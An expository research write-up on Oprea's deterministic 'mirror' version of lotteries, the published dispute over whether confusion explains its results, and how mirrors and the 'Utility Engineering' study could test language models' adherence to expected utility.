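If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. To decide well, it has to solve the question, judge its own confidence and weigh the expected score. The models did not refuse in the ideal pattern, and the researchers suspected that they had trouble with expected values mainly when they had to combine them with the other tasks. They therefore designed a "pure gambling" task that required only the expected-value step. An experiment with a calculator could similarly isolate the arithmetic by giving some models the finished expressions and others the finished results.

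### Oprea's mirrors: lotteries without risk

These methods all try to remove the arithmetic and see whether the violations remain. In an experiment on people, Oprea instead removed the risk and kept the arithmetic.

Participants saw a set of 100 boxes with money in them. In one task, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 contained nothing. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box drawn at random, which is a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the total in all the boxes divided by 100:

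(90 × 25 + 10 × 0) / 100 = $22.50

The mirror pays the lottery's expected value for certain. Valuing it takes the same calculation, but attitudes to risk don't affect the answer, so anyone who values it at less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

In the main experiment, 184 participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. A computer randomly assigned each person to see either the lotteries or the mirrors first.

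With the lotteries, participants showed what economists call the fourfold pattern. They undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones. For losses the pattern was reversed, so they seemed to seek risk when a loss was likely and avoid it when unlikely. They also showed loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains. Prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility, explains both by people's attitudes to risk and loss.

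The mirrors produced almost the same results. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Participants who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value with lotteries (correlation 0.68). Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, the result expected if attitudes to risk alone caused it.

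Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly and make a rough guess instead. His evidence is against poor arithmetic as the explanation. In a further experiment with 90 people, he used 4 boxes instead of 100, so that a 75% chance became three boxes out of four, and in some tasks he replaced $25 with $20. The easier numbers made little difference.

A low removal rate is hard to interpret. If a model's violations persist when it is given correct products, the cause may be a real preference or a rule of thumb that the model applies without using the products, and a calculator changes neither.

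### The dispute over the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, argue that the experiment confused its participants. They found that 75% made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose dominated options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the other 25%, the typical participant did not show the pattern in mirrors.

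Confusion alone could produce the fourfold pattern. On a list of sure amounts from $0 to $25, a person who switches at a random row will value everything at about $12.50 on average. That is too low for a mirror worth $22.50 and too high for one worth $2.50. The confused participants would therefore appear to undervalue likely gains and overvalue unlikely ones in both lotteries and mirrors.

*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) argues that the result depends on using the median, since the mean valuation within the same 25% still showed the pattern in mirrors. Both claims can be true. If 60% of people value a mirror correctly at $22.50 and 40% value it at $12.50, the median is exactly right, but the mean is $18.50. The pattern would then come from a large minority rather than from everyone, which is a weaker claim than the original paper's but still important.

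*New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that 55% of participants failed a test of whether they assign higher values to options that are obviously better. If the price lists produce errors this basic, they may not show how people value either lotteries or mirrors. However, Oprea's original paper cites a follow-up study by Vieider in which people chose between two options, without a price list, and again treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically.

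The dispute leaves unclear how much of people's behaviour comes from misunderstanding the task, but it doesn't undermine the logic of the comparison. An experimenter who uses mirrors has to show that participants understand how the mirrors pay out.

### Mirrors for language models

The mirror of lottery A has 37 boxes with $1,840 in each and 63 empty ones. It pays the total divided by 100, which is $680.80. The mirror of B has 62 boxes with $1,090 in each and pays $675.80. A model should choose the mirror of A whatever its attitude to risk. The table shows how often different kinds of model would choose B if the researcher puts each option first in half of the trials.

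| Model | B among lotteries | B among mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with random errors of $5 in each total | 24% | 24% |
| Square-root utility, perfect arithmetic | 100% | 0% |
| Square-root utility, with the same random errors | Almost 100% | 24% |
| Always picks the option listed second | 50% | 50% |

Mirrors have an advantage over supplied products because the researcher never shows the model an expected value, so the lottery prompt doesn't hint at what to maximise. Mirrors also work for tests of independence. If a model violates the axiom equally often with lotteries and with mirrors, its violations are not evidence of a preference that conflicts with expected utility.

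The last row of the table shows that a model can make a mistake in a mirror without miscalculating. Supplying the correct totals would help identify such mistakes. A mirror's total is the amount the model will receive, so a model that still chooses B has either misunderstood the payment rule or isn't using the numbers. Oprea expects that telling people the expected value would reduce their errors much more in mirrors than in lotteries, because a person who knows a lottery's expected value still has to decide how much risk to accept. Testing models on lotteries and mirrors, each with and without the totals, would show whether the same is true of them.

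Some of the problems with the human experiment are easy to avoid. A researcher can start a new conversation for every question, so that the questions about lotteries can't influence the answers about mirrors. The researcher can also have models choose directly between two options instead of using price lists, and ask them to explain the payment rule before they choose, although a correct explanation doesn't guarantee they will apply it.

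A harder problem is that a model may treat a mirror and a lottery as different kinds of question. The mirror reads like a school arithmetic problem and the lottery like a request for a decision, so the model may calculate in one and guess in the other. Error rates on mirrors would then understate error rates on lotteries. Oprea describes a similar effect in people, from an experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which participants bid too much for an object of uncertain value. The rate of overbidding was 20 percentage points lower when the object was certain to be worth its expected value and the problem was otherwise the same. He therefore treats errors in mirrors as a lower bound on the errors people make with lotteries, and the same caution should apply to models.

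### Outcomes without a numerical worth

A model can be given correct products only if the outcomes have numerical values. *Utility Engineering* tested expected utility on a much wider range of outcomes, most of which have no price. Its 500 descriptions of possible states of the world include "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property".

The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. They did the same for lotteries over the outcomes. Under expected utility theory, a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so the researchers measured the average gap between the two. More capable models had smaller gaps, both for lotteries with stated probabilities and for what the researchers call implicit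 lotteries, where the model has to judge the probabilities itself. For example, a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 is an implicit lottery over the candidates who could win. For implicit lotteries, the correlation between the size of the gap and a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.68.

Better arithmetic is a less plausible explanation for the improvement on implicit lotteries than on explicit ones, such as a 50% chance of $100, because the implicit prompts contain no probabilities or payoffs to multiply. More capable models may simply know more about the candidates or answer more consistently.

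A researcher would need the utilities to supply correct products for these lotteries, and could get them only from the model's own choices. A ranking of the outcomes does not determine the utilities. Suppose a model prefers outcome Z to Y and Y to X. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for X, Y and Z fit that ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 10. An even chance of X or Z is worth 2 on the first scale, the same as Y, but 5.5 on the second, where Y is still worth 2.

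*Utility Engineering* estimates the distances between outcomes from how often a model picks one over another. An outcome the model chooses 95% of the time gets a much higher utility than one it chooses 55% of the time. But a model can be almost certain about a small difference, as most people are when choosing $101 over $100, so these distances may not match the ones that determine its choices under risk. If a lottery's utility differs from the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, the model may have violated expected utility, or the estimated utilities may be on the wrong scale. A calculator can't resolve this, because it only multiplies probabilities by the utilities the researcher enters and doesn't measure how much the model values each outcome.
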